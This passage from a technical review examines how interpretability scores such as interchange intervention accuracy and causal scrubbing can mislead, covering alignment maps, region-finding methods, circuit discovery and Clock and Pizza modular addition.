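Noise can also produce an IIA of 0.81, if every swap has an 81% chance of success regardless of the inputs. Computing each input's success rate over many partners distinguishes noise from a region. If the region covers 90% of inputs and no outputs agree by chance, inputs inside it succeed with 90% of their partners and inputs outside it succeed with none. If there is only noise, every input has a success rate near 81%.

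The contrast is weaker when chance agreement is high. For p = 0.5 and c = 0.5, inputs in the region succeed with 75% of partners and inputs outside it with 50%. About a hundred partners per input are enough to detect this gap, since the sampling error on each rate is then four or five percentage points.

A wrong place and a wrong hypothesis are harder to tell apart, because either can give every input a middling rate. The results by layer for the two-pair task suggest trying many places before giving up on a hypothesis. But failure at every place tried could mean that the network computes something else or that the search missed the right place. It helps to compare rival hypotheses at the same places with the same search, as Geiger and colleagues did with the identity of the first object.

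### Scores that rise without merit

The trivial model is the simplest way to get a high score, because it has no intermediate variables to swap and so cannot fail a swap. A hypothesis whose only variable is the final answer tells us almost as little. Activations near the end of the network carry the answer, so replacing them with those from the source input produces the source's answer. Li and colleagues found a nearly perfect alignment of this sort at the last position of their logic network, which shows only that the answer is present where the network outputs it.

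A more serious problem is the *alignment map*, the function that transforms activations before the swap and back again afterwards. In DAS this is a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* what happens if it can be any reversible function. They proved that, under five assumptions, there is an alignment map that gives any algorithm for the task a perfect IIA on any network that solves it. The assumptions are:

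- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain roughly why this is possible. If every input produces distinct activations, a complicated enough map can identify the input from its activations, and therefore the value the algorithm's variable should have. If every output is reachable, the map can convert the swapped activations into ones that produce the answer the algorithm requires. The map then performs the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions realistic, and show that the second almost always holds in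 transformers before training, ignoring rounding. The third can fail in theory for models with very large vocabularies.

They then tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. On the two-pair task, the score with a linear map again dropped sharply by the third layer. A non-linear map, built from a small reversible neural network, scored nearly perfectly at all three layers, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the type of map. With the most complex map, even an untrained network scored above 0.80.

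The second task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm's one variable records whether the names follow the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest never learned the task, yet non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with them too. The alignment was perfect for untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but a sufficiently complex map scored nearly perfectly at every step, including the first.

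A high IIA from a powerful map isn't evidence that the network runs the algorithm. Researchers usually respond by restricting the map, most often to rotations, because they assume that networks store information along directions in their activations. The same experiments give this assumption some support, since the linear map's score on the largest model rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps. They also point to work showing that networks store some information non-linearly, which a linear map would miss.

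Rotations can also overfit. When Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks, it could not raise the score above chance in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. The false matches in *Parasite Features*, such as the verb that seemed to depend on gender, also came from a simple direction in the activations.

Testing the map on new kinds of input is more informative. In the sentence task, the non-linear map did well on new sentences but failed when they contained names that weren't in its training data. It had apparently learned something about particular names instead of finding where the model stores their order. Researchers can also run the same search on an untrained copy of the network, as they do for probes, and measure how much higher the trained network scores.

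None of these checks guarantees that only one algorithm will fit the network. Sutter and colleagues cite work by Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), which showed that many algorithms can align with the same network. A high score for one algorithm therefore doesn't rule out another, which has to be tested too.

### What a perfect score leaves open

Geiger and colleagues also studied a version of BERT trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". They hypothesized that the model computes whether the first word implies the second and stores the result as one variable. DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 1.00. But the researchers could split the aligned part into two smaller parts that carried the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The aligned part held both words, so swapping it also swapped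 the relation between them. A similar attempt to split the variable failed in the network that compares pairs of objects, which is better evidence that this network stores the comparison itself.

IIA also compares only the final outputs. Suppose someone hypothesizes that a network computes X + Y and then adds Z, and includes an extra variable D = X − Y in the hypothesis. Nothing in the hypothesis depends on D, so swapping D should not change the output. Any part of the network that doesn't affect the output will therefore get a perfect score as the location of D, even though the network may never compute X − Y.

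Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures systematically in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. They took ten systems with known explanations, including a gas of simulated particles, an early microprocessor and a transformer compiled from a written program, made invalid explanations for each, and compared more than thirty measures. They also built six small tests in which the invalid case either behaves like the valid one in ordinary use or fails only under particular interventions. IIA distinguished valid from invalid in two of the six.

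Their alternative, the *causal abstraction error*, distinguished them in all six. It can compare intermediate variables as well as outputs. It also puts random values in the parts of the system that are irrelevant according to the explanation, to check that those parts have no effect. Without this check, the measure missed two of the six failures. The result comes from systems built or chosen to have clean explanations, so it shows that IIA can miss faults but not how often it misses them in language models. Méloux and colleagues add that their measure takes the alignment as given, so a sufficiently contrived map could also pass.

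Another limit is where the replacement activations come from. The strict definition of an abstraction covers every setting of the activations, including ones that no input produces. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) shows that interchange interventions test a weaker condition, because they use only activations that the network produces itself. The weaker condition may be enough to explain what a network does on real inputs. But mixing parts from two inputs can create combinations that never occur naturally, so even these tests go somewhat beyond the network's ordinary behaviour.

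An explanation with a rare fault can get a perfect score on a sample of pairs. If it fails on 1% of random swaps, it takes about 300 swaps to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Méloux and colleagues measured how this number grows, using compiled transformers that rank the numbers in a list and a wrong explanation that fails only when the first number is the smallest. The number of interventions needed to find a failure grew in proportion to the failure's rarity and did not depend on the size of the network.

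### Guarantees for a stated set of swaps

Researchers can use statistics to determine how precise a score is once they have specified which inputs and swaps it should cover. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) shows how much the choice of swaps matters. The network in his main experiment recognises handwritten digits and has 512 units in its second hidden layer. The proposed explanations are compressed versions with 256 units in that layer. Each test takes two images, swaps each of the 256 units between them with a fixed probability (the swap rate), and checks whether the original and compressed networks give the same answer.

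| How the layer was compressed | Swap rate 0.1 | Swap rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the units that vary most | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merging units | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Keeping units at random | 0.954 | 0.521 |

At the lower swap rate, about 26 units come from the other image, and even a compressed network with randomly chosen units looks faithful. At the higher rate, about 128 units do, and none of the three comes close to 0.90. The two columns measure faithfulness under different conditions, and neither is the true score, so readers need the swap rate to know what a reported score measures.

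Asiaee gives an interval that contains, with a chosen confidence, the long-run score for a stated choice of inputs and swaps. After 5,000 tests, a standard bound gives a margin of ±0.019 at 95% confidence, provided the researcher fixed the number of tests in advance. Researchers often watch the score as it comes in and stop when it looks good, which makes that margin too narrow. A margin of ±0.046 stays valid however often they look.

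A second type of interval accounts for how much the results vary, and needs far fewer tests when nearly all of them succeed. Certifying that merging units scores at least 0.90 at the lower swap rate took 93 tests with this interval instead of 1,219. Asiaee's method also lets researchers concentrate on swaps they expect to fail, then reweight the results so that the score still applies to the original mix of swaps.

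These guarantees apply to the average score and don't identify its cause. If the chance rate is 0.5, a certified IIA of 0.625 could still come from a hypothesis that holds on half the inputs or from one that is unreliable on all of them. Asiaee likewise distinguishes estimating a score reliably from knowing whether the explanation captures the network's causal structure.

### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treats a hypothesis as a statement about which activations one can replace without affecting the network's behaviour, and tests it by making those replacements. Suppose the hypothesis is again P = X + Y, and the input is (1, 2, 3). Scrubbing takes the activations for P from another input with the same X + Y, such as (2, 1, 7). If those activations carry P, the answer remains 6. If they carry Y + Z, the answer becomes 1 + 8 = 9. Scrubbing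 also replaces all activations that are irrelevant under the hypothesis with activations from arbitrary inputs. The usual score compares the network's average error before and after all these replacements.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested the method on small programs with known structure. In one test the program added four digits in a particular order, and hypotheses with the wrong order generally scored worse the more steps they had wrong. But the method had a smaller version of the trivial model's problem, because it could not tell apart hypotheses that describe the same part of a program as different procedures with the same results. For example, if a hypothesis says only that part of a network sorts a list, scrubbing does not show which sorting procedure the network uses.

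The other failure comes from averaging the error across inputs. One program added up a list of numbers and then mistakenly added 2, so its error was always 2. The last number in each list was either 1 or −1. The false hypothesis was that the program ignores this last number, so scrubbing replaced it at random. In a quarter of cases the replacement cancelled the mistake and the error fell to 0, in another quarter it rose to 4, and in the rest it stayed at 2. The average was still 2, so the false hypothesis got a perfect score. IIA avoids this problem because it marks each swap as a success or a failure before averaging. For scrubbing, the remedy is to look at the error on each input separately, which reveals the 0s and 4s.

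## Finding the inputs on which an explanation holds

An overall score does not show which inputs a hypothesis fails on, and sorting inputs by hand works only if the researcher guesses the right property. Two recent methods automate the search by running swaps between every pair of inputs, then looking for groups within which the swaps succeed.

### A graph of successful swaps

The approach began when Geiger, Richardson and Potts trained BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs from it in a single word (*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, 2020). "This is a pug" implies "this is a dog", but adding "not" to both sentences reverses the implication. They hypothesized that BERT computes one intermediate variable, the relation between the two words, and reverses this relation if the sentences contain "not".

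They picked a place in BERT's third layer and ran a swap there for every ordered pair of 2,678 examples, about 7 million swaps. They then built a graph in which each example is a point, and a line joins two examples if the swap gave the predicted output in both directions. A group in which a line joins every two members is a *clique*, and the hypothesis holds for every swap within it. An exact search for the largest clique would take too long on a graph of this size, so they used a quick approximate search. It found separate cliques of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples.

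Random results would produce some cliques too. If each pair of examples were joined with probability one half, the expected number of cliques with k members among n examples would be C(n, k) × 2^(−k(k−1)/2), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k examples from n. For cliques of more than 20, this is less than one hundred-millionth. The examples in the clique of 98 also had words in common, using only 13 of the dataset's 69 hyponyms (the narrower word in a word pair, like "pug"). The clique covers less than 4% of the examples, but the researchers point out that BERT might follow the algorithm on many more of them, perhaps by storing the relation in different places for different inputs.

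A large clique can also be worthless as evidence. If every example in it has the same relation between the words, no swap should change the output, so even a place that the network ignores would pass every test. The 2020 study therefore kept only cliques that contained both relations. Geiger and colleagues (2021) required at least one impactful pair, for which the hypothesis predicts a changed output. On a harder task with 1,000 examples, they found much larger cliques in BERT, which had learned the task, than in an older type of network that had not learned it.

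This criterion is strict about swaps, since a single failed swap keeps an input out of the clique. But it requires little variation in the variable's value. A clique of 300 examples would qualify if 299 of them had the same value and only one had a different value.

### Combining several hypotheses

Pîslar and colleagues thought that requiring a perfect explanation was too rigid. Their method allows a chosen rate of failure and can apply different hypotheses to different inputs. They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. Each hypothesis uses one variable, P, to describe a state that the network might be in at some layer. In the early states P holds X, Y or Z alone, in the middle ones the sum of two of them, and in the last the full sum. They treat the last as the trivial model, because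 swapping in the full sum from a source input only reproduces that input's answer.

A *combined causal model* splits the inputs into regions and gives each region its own hypothesis. If a variable V belongs to the hypothesis for region Δ, then

V = its usual rule, if the input is in Δ; V = ∅ (no value), otherwise

In the paper's illustration, the network adds X and Y first when X is at most 3, and Y and Z first when X is 4, 5 or 6. For larger X, the combined model does not specify the steps. When (X, Y, Z) is (2, 5, 4), the combined model computes 2 + 5 = 7 and then 7 + 4 = 11. For (5, 5, 4), it computes 5 + 4 = 9 and then 5 + 9 = 14. For (8, 5, 4), it gives only the answer, 17.

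The *strength* of a combined model is the share of inputs that it does not leave to the trivial model, here 60%. Strength and faithfulness pull against each other. Giving every input to the trivial model yields perfect faithfulness and zero strength, while giving every input to "X + Y first" yields full strength and whatever IIA that hypothesis happens to have. The method looks for the strongest combination at a given level of faithfulness:

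1. For each hypothesis, learn an alignment with distributed alignment search, using all the inputs.
2. For each hypothesis, run swaps in both directions between every two inputs. Give the pair a weight of 1 if both swaps succeed, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does. With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 pairs, so this takes nearly a million swaps per hypothesis.
3. Choose a faithfulness threshold λ. For each hypothesis, go through the inputs from the best connected to the worst, and add an input to the region only if the average weight of the pairs in the region stays at or above λ.
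4. Keep the hypothesis with the largest region, remove its inputs, and repeat with the inputs that remain.
5. Leave any inputs that fit no hypothesis to the trivial model.

The paper's text describes adding inputs until the accuracy "exceeds" λ, but the pseudocode shows that the search should reject an input if adding it would bring the accuracy below λ.

A small example in the paper has eight inputs, which form 28 pairs. Under one hypothesis, the pairs' weights add up to 8, giving an IIA of 0.29. With λ = 0.4, the search finds a region of five inputs whose ten pairs average 0.45, a faithfulness that is higher but still low. Under the other hypothesis, activations can't be swapped successfully between any of the three remaining inputs, so these are assigned to the trivial model.

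Because λ applies to an average, a region may contain inputs on which the hypothesis fails completely. Suppose the hypothesis works perfectly on 95% of a region's inputs and never works on the other 5%. If no outputs agree by chance, the region has an IIA of 0.95², or 0.9025, and passes a threshold of 0.9.

The average also covers only pairs inside the same region. The combined model gives P no value when the source comes from outside the region, so there is no prediction to test. A combined model can therefore score 1.00 even if every swap between its regions fails. This makes its score hard to compare with an ordinary IIA, which includes those swaps.

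### What the combinations explained

On the addition task, no single hypothesis fitted layer 7 well. Combining "Y alone" with "X + Y", for example, covered more inputs at high faithfulness than either did separately, and combining all the hypotheses covered the most. This advantage appeared at faithfulness thresholds from 0.9 to 1.0 but not at 0.8.

The second task was to evaluate logical expressions of the form op₁(op₂(X) B op₃(Y)). Each op is either "not" or nothing, B is either "and" or "or", and X and Y are each true or false, which gives 64 inputs. At layer 10 and perfect faithfulness, the hypotheses "X" and "op₂(X)" each covered at most half of the inputs, while their combination covered 75%. Another combination covered 88%, though each of its parts covered less than half. At a threshold of 0.8, the combinations again had no advantage, because each single hypothesis already covered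 all 64 inputs.

The 75% is weak evidence that the chosen place carries anything, because a network that ignores the place would reach the same figure. No swap would change that network's output. X is true in 32 of the 64 inputs, and swapping X among these should change nothing, so the hypothesis "X" fits all 32. X is false in the other 32 inputs. In 16 of those, nothing precedes X, so op₂(X) is false as well, and the hypothesis "op₂(X)" fits all 16 for the same reason. The first hypothesis thus covers 50% of the inputs, and the two together cover 75%.

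These places probably had some effect. A place with no effect would score about 0.75 over all pairs, whereas each hypothesis scored at least 0.8. The combination that covered 88% also beats its baseline of 75%. But a search of this kind would produce the experiment's most quoted comparison, 75% against 50%, even at a place with no effect.

The addition task is less prone to this problem because its variables take more values. The largest group of triples that share a value of Z, or of X + Y, contains 100 of the 1,000 inputs, so at a place that the network ignores, each hypothesis would be perfectly faithful on only 10% of the inputs.

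Neither experiment used held-out data. The alignments for the logic task came from 4,096 training pairs, the number of ordered pairs that 64 inputs can form, and the search for regions then used the same 64 inputs. This matters less when those are the only possible inputs, but the alignments could still have fit peculiarities of individual pairs.

### Different algorithms, or one computation cut at a layer

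The addition result does not necessarily mean that GPT-2 adds some triples in one order and others in another. The paper's illustration, with its strategies for small and large X, suggests different orders, but the researchers also describe the regions as different points of a computational process, which is a weaker claim. A network might add X and Y first on every input but finish that step at layer 6 for some triples and layer 8 for others. There would then be two regions at layer 7, although the network uses only one algorithm.

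The scores at other layers fit this second reading well. Up to layer 4, the researchers could locate X, Y and Z separately. By layer 11, only the full sum remained. In between, the scores changed gradually, and "X + Y" and "Z alone" were the most accurate hypotheses. These two are compatible, since a network that has added X and Y still has to keep Z somewhere. "Y alone" and "X + Y" are also compatible, since they describe the same procedure before and after its first addition.

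The regions could arise even if the network treated every triple the same way. Suppose at layer 7 the aligned part carries nine tenths of the influence of X + Y on the answer, and the rest travels by another route. If X + Y is 5 in the base and 15 in the source, a swap should raise the answer by 10 but raises it by only 9. If the two sums differ by 4 or less, the error is at most 0.4 and disappears when the network rounds to a whole number. All triples with X + Y from 9 to 13 would then form a perfect region containing 44% of the inputs. Sums from 4 to 8 and from 14 to 18 would form two more, with 25% of the inputs each.

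Such regions have arbitrary edges. In the example, sums from 8 to 12, which cover 43% of the inputs, would serve almost as well as sums from 9 to 13. If the network instead switched algorithms at X = 3, moving the boundary to 4 would add inputs that fail when paired with most of the others. Comparing several large overlapping regions would therefore help tell a switch from an approximation, but a greedy search returns only one region.

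A more direct test would follow the same triples from layer to layer. If the network runs one computation at different speeds, triples that fit "Y alone" at layer 7 should fit "X + Y" a layer or two later. If it runs different algorithms, some triples should pass through "Y + Z" and never through "X + Y". This test could still mislead, because an alignment with 256 dimensions can hold X and Y separately, and swapping both numbers has the same effect as swapping their sum. Showing that the network has formed the sum would also require showing that X can no longer be swapped by itself. The published results from one layer are compatible with different algorithms, but one gradual computation explains them with fewer assumptions.

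### Bucketing

Li and colleagues start from a single hypothesis and look for the inputs on which it holds. They first keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that ordinary mistakes do not count against the hypothesis. They then find an alignment with an intermediate score and build an *interchangeability graph*, which is like the graph from 2020. Finally, they divide the graph into regions, or *buckets*, and train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

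For the third step they search for near-cliques, in which lines join at least 98% of the pairs. A bucket of 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs, so up to 99 pairs can be unjoined. The search starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs and keeps adding whichever input leaves the highest share of joined pairs, until any addition would bring the share below 98%. The largest result becomes a bucket. The search then runs again on the remaining inputs, and any left at the end form one last bucket. Unlike in the combined models, several buckets can belong to the same hypothesis. The researchers also check how often swaps between buckets succeed.

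#### The logic task

The first experiment used the network that evaluates "(A and B) or C". The hypothesis had one variable, the final answer, and the alignment scored about 0.78. If A, B and C are independent and each true half the time, a location in the network that carries only C should score about 0.81. An imperfect alignment could explain the difference.

The same assumptions predict what the buckets contain. The inputs with "A and B" false make up 75% of all inputs and form a clique. A swap between one of these and an input with "A and B" true works in both directions only if C is true in both. The 2% tolerance would therefore let in a few inputs with "A and B" true, about one in every fifty members. As predicted, Li and colleagues found a bucket in which "A and B" is almost always false. They trained one classifier on the truth values of A, B and C and another on the network's internal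 features, and the two largely agreed on new inputs.

They then made "A and B" a separate variable. They found a nearly perfect alignment for it at one place and a partial one at an earlier place, where bucketing separated the inputs by the value of A. They conclude that the network computes "A and B" first and then combines it with C, rather than using the equivalent formula "(A or C) and (B or C)". The nearly perfect alignment is good evidence for this, because the other formula never computes "A and B".

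The further split by A is harder to interpret. Whenever A is false, "A and B" is false too, so no swap in that bucket should change anything. A place that carries B should also show a split by A, yet a separate search located A there.

#### Retrieving a name from a list

In the second experiment, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small language model from Google, was given ten sentences like "John fills a cup with beer" and asked who filled a particular container. According to the *position hypothesis*, the model finds the relevant sentence's position in the list and then retrieves the person at that position. If the source question is about the third sentence and the base question is about the eighth, the swap should make the model output the name of the person in the base's third sentence.

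The researchers swapped all the activations at the last token of layer 15 without using a learned rotation, which removes one opportunity for overfitting. Among 512 prompts, only 24% of pairs were consistent in both directions. The bucketing search then found a region mainly containing questions about positions 0, 1, 2 and 9, counting from 0, while questions about positions 3 to 8 fell outside it.

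The 24% is close to what this region would produce. If questions are spread evenly over the ten positions, both inputs fall in the region for 16% of pairs. In another 6% of pairs, both inputs fall outside the region but ask about the same position, so the swap should change nothing. Together these give 22%.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger had already noticed that the position hypothesis works at the ends of the list and fails in the middle, where other retrieval mechanisms also matter. Bucketing recovered this pattern without anyone sorting the prompts by position. On new prompts, a classifier given only the position selected inputs with an IIA of 90%. A second classifier was given features from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a short list of active features from a large learned dictionary. This classifier selected inputs with an IIA of 98%, so the model's internal state predicts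 where the hypothesis holds better than position alone does.

#### Recalling a city's language

The third experiment tested whether one part of the activations in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, holds the language spoken in a city. If so, swapping that part between Paris and San Francisco should change the language the model names but not the country, continent or time zone. Li and colleagues trained an alignment at layer 14, but its IIA on held-out data was only 14.3%, and lines joined about 10% of the pairs in the graph.

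Bucketing produced one region of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of around 98%, and left a remainder with a very low IIA. A classifier assigned new cities to these buckets with 90% accuracy. The researchers conclude that the alignment preserves coarse groups of languages but does not represent language in general.

A simpler explanation is that the swapped part has no effect on the answer. Swaps between cities with the same language would then succeed, because the language shouldn't change, and all others would fail. The largest bucket would be the most common language, the next largest would be the second most common, and the overall score would be low. The experiment found this pattern. To separate the two explanations, one could check whether the model kept naming the base city's language in the failed swaps.

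The same comparison can be made for all the buckets:

| Region | IIA inside the region | IIA if the network ignored the place |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, "A and B" false | at least 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Logic, "A and B" true | high | 1.00 |
| Names, positions 0, 1, 2 and 9 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| English-speaking cities | about 0.98 | 1.00 |

The last column assumes that C is true half the time and that the four positions are equally common. The scores for the first and third regions are evidence for their hypotheses, because the network's output follows the source on many swaps that should change it. The other two scores would be just as high if the place had no effect on the output.

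### Whether enough regions make any hypothesis fit

If the inputs can be divided in any way, any hypothesis can be made to hold. In the extreme case, every input gets its own region, so there are no pairs left on which the hypothesis could fail. For a variable with two possible values, two regions are enough to give any hypothesis about it a perfect score at any place the network ignores, because each region contains only one of the values. An unrestricted division into regions is therefore as uninformative as the unrestricted alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues studied.

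One defence is to find the regions on some inputs and score them on others. Statisticians use the same rule when looking for groups of people who respond differently to a treatment. Athey and Imbens (2015), in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, call an estimate "honest" if the groups are chosen using one sample and the effect in each is measured on another. In their simulations, this produced confidence intervals that contained the true effect about as often as they should. The 98% for the name-retrieval classifiers also comes from prompts that were not used to find the region. A score like this should be reported with the share of new inputs that the classifier accepts, because a stricter classifier can raise the score by accepting fewer.

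Testing on new data guards against regions that fit noise, but not against regions where the test can't detect a bad alignment. The classifier for cities worked on new cities, but the English-speaking region would still score close to 1 if the alignment did nothing. Because that region has no impactful pairs, it would help to score only such pairs, or at least to report how many there are.

Researchers can also run the entire search on networks that should have nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes doing this for any interpretability method, with randomised copies of the network. If B copies go through the same procedure, the p-value is

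p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1)

With 99 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. For regions, the score could be the strength reached at a fixed faithfulness. If random copies of the logic network also reached 75%, the published 75% would not count as evidence. This check is useful because it tests the alignment and the division into regions together, and both can overfit.

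Another defence is to penalise each added region. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) defines a network's mechanisms as the set of components that gives the shortest description of its behaviour on each data point. The components should match the network, be simple, and be few for any one input. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) scores an explanation by the complexity of describing its structure plus the difficulty of interpreting its parts. Neither paper applies the idea to regions, but the extension is straightforward. A new region is justified only if the improvement in predictions outweighs the added complexity of describing it.

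The number of bits needed to describe a region depends on whether a rule picks it out. "X is at most 3" specifies one of three variables and one of ten cut-offs, which takes about 5 bits. An arbitrary selection from 1,000 triples can take up to 1,000 bits, one for each triple. In the Boolean task, listing which of three groups each of the 64 inputs belongs to takes about 100 bits, whereas listing the network's answers takes only 64. The longer list might still be worthwhile, since it also predicts the results of several thousand swaps. But a reader would learn little from an explanation longer than a table of the answers. There is also no neutral way to assign description lengths, and *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* calls the cost of interpretation subjective.

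It is better still to name the region before running the search. The ends of the list in the name-retrieval task meet this standard, because an earlier study had found the same pattern by another method. "A and B is false" comes close, since that boundary follows from assuming that the place carries only C. The greedy search for combined models returns a list of inputs. Someone would have to find a rule for the list and test it on another network or task, because with 64 inputs, or even 1,000, there may be no new ones left to test it on.

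Together, these requirements answer the objection for only some results. The name-retrieval region has a simple description that predates the search, scores high on new prompts, and includes many swaps that should change the answer. The regions for languages meet only the requirement about new data. The Boolean combinations have not met any of the three.

### Swapping between regions

A network may use the same mechanism on both sides of a boundary between inputs, even when the boundary is real. The evidence for this comes from research on *circuits*, which are small sets of a network's components and connections that can do a task by themselves when the rest of the network is disabled or given irrelevant activations.

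Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for circuits in five language models that had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by following "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They divided the inputs by how common the words were in the models' training data and searched for a circuit three times in each group, which gave 75 circuits across the five models. The circuits differed between groups, but mostly because of the search itself rather than because the models handled rare and common words separately. In the largest model, two circuits from different groups shared 37% of their connections on average, compared with 39% for two circuits from the same group.

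The researchers then tested each circuit on the other groups. Connections found in only one group's circuits helped on all the groups. In every model but the smallest, the connections shared by most groups were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Exchanging activations between groups also did no harm. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this *phantom specialization*. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In these transformers, the circuits for the two cues differed in function as well as in their parts.

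The equivalent test for regions is a swap across the boundary. If the swap gives the predicted result, the boundary is probably a product of the search and the regions should be merged. If it fails, the regions might use different algorithms, or the same algorithm with the variable stored in different places. Bucketing includes this test, while combined models leave these swaps out of the score.

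In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) studied the opposite mistake, putting two mechanisms into one region. They searched for a single circuit on an equal mixture of addition problems and name-retrieval questions. A circuit found on addition alone recovered 92% of the model's performance on addition and none on retrieval. The circuit found on the mixture recovered 92% on addition and 70% on retrieval, so one could not tell from its high score that it contained two mechanisms. Most of its connections came from one or the other of the circuits found on each task separately.

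Their remedy is to group the inputs by which connections matter most for each one, then find a circuit for each group. As a baseline, they split the same inputs at random. They tried this on variants of the same task, such as questions about the first and the eighth item in a list. Across 136 pairs of variants, circuits worked in both directions for 43 pairs, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7.

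The 86 one-way cases are ambiguous, because a larger circuit may work on more inputs just by containing more connections. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task, for example, circuits from rare words were larger and transferred better. The 7 pairs with no transfer are the clearest evidence of different mechanisms. In 4 of them, grouping the inputs produced circuits that each covered a different variant, and in a fifth pair the pattern was weaker. The random split produced a boundary in 2 pairs. For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently more distinct than those from the random split.

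## Several imperfect algorithms side by side: modular addition

Dividing inputs into regions assigns each input to one mechanism. A network can also run several mechanisms on every input and add their logits, so that some make up for the weaknesses of others. The best-studied example is modular addition, where a + b modulo p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. On a clock, for example, eight hours after 6 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 6 + 8 = 2 modulo 12. For p = 59 there are only 3,481 pairs of inputs, so researchers can check all of them.

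### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 and worked out how it gets its answers. They found that the network places the numbers on circles. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is the circle's *frequency*. At frequency 1 the numbers go around in order, and at frequency 17 each number is 17 places further around than the one before. The algorithm they proposed, now known as the *Clock*, has three steps:

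1. Turn a and b into the points (cos wa, sin wa) and (cos wb, sin wb).
2. Find the point at angle w(a + b), using the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and a similar one for the sine.
3. Give each possible answer c the logit cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only at the right answer.

With a single circle, the right answer's logit is only slightly higher than the next best. For p = 59, the right answer gets 1 and its two neighbours on the circle always get cos(2π/59), or 0.994. Adding the logits from several circles makes the margin much larger, because numbers that are neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on another. With frequencies 3, 17 and 44 weighted equally, the right answer gets a total of 3 and the best wrong answer gets 1.94.

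The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the logits across all inputs and answers. Removing any one of the five from the logits significantly increased the network's loss (its training error), while removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%.

### Averaging points

The Clock has to multiply quantities that depend on a by quantities that depend on b. Attention can do this, because it multiplies the information from each token by a weight that depends on the input. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, asked what happens without this ability. Their Model B was an ordinary one-layer transformer, and their Model A gave every token the same fixed attention weight, so its attention layer could only add the two embeddings together. (One passage in the paper swaps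 the labels, but Model A is the Pizza network and Model B the Clock network.)

The *Pizza* algorithm starts with the same two points on a circle, then takes the point halfway between them. On an ordinary clock face, with p = 12 and frequency 1, five ways to make 8 look like this:

| Sum | Where the midpoint lies | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | at 4 | 1.00 |
| 3 + 5 | towards 4 | 0.87 |
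| 2 + 6 | towards 4 | 0.50 |
| 1 + 7 | at the centre | 0.00 |
| 10 + 10 | at 10 | 1.00 |

All five midpoints lie on the line through 4 and 10. Each possible answer has its own line through the centre, and the region nearest to a line looks like a pair of opposite pizza slices. To get from the line to the answer, the network has to double the midpoint's angle. The 4 is at 120 degrees and the 10 at 300 degrees, and doubling either gives 240 degrees, the position of 8. The resulting logit is

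|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the Clock's logit. The first factor is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite each other. Modulo 12, the sums 1 + 7, 2 + 8 and 3 + 9 have different answers (8, 10 and 0), but all three midpoints are at the centre. The first factor is then zero, so every answer gets the same logit. With p = 59 no two numbers are exactly opposite, but for the worst pairs the logits shrink to less than 3% of full size, so small errors elsewhere in the network can change the answer.

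A network can approximate the doubling step without multiplying the inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| stays within about 0.17 of cos 2t for any angle t, and absolute values are easy to build from ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Trained networks use a finer version of this approximation. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that the neurons of a Pizza network approximate an integral, each contributing the area of one thin rectangle under a curve. In the network they examined most closely, the average error was 3 to 5%, depending on the frequency.

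Individual neurons are therefore much less reliable than the circle they belong to. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, describe the neurons' combined output as a majority vote. They trained a simpler network with 512 neurons on addition modulo 23. Each neuron ended up with one frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 possible frequencies. Within each frequency, the neurons' peaks were spread evenly around the circle, so their errors largely cancelled.

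### Circles with different blind spots

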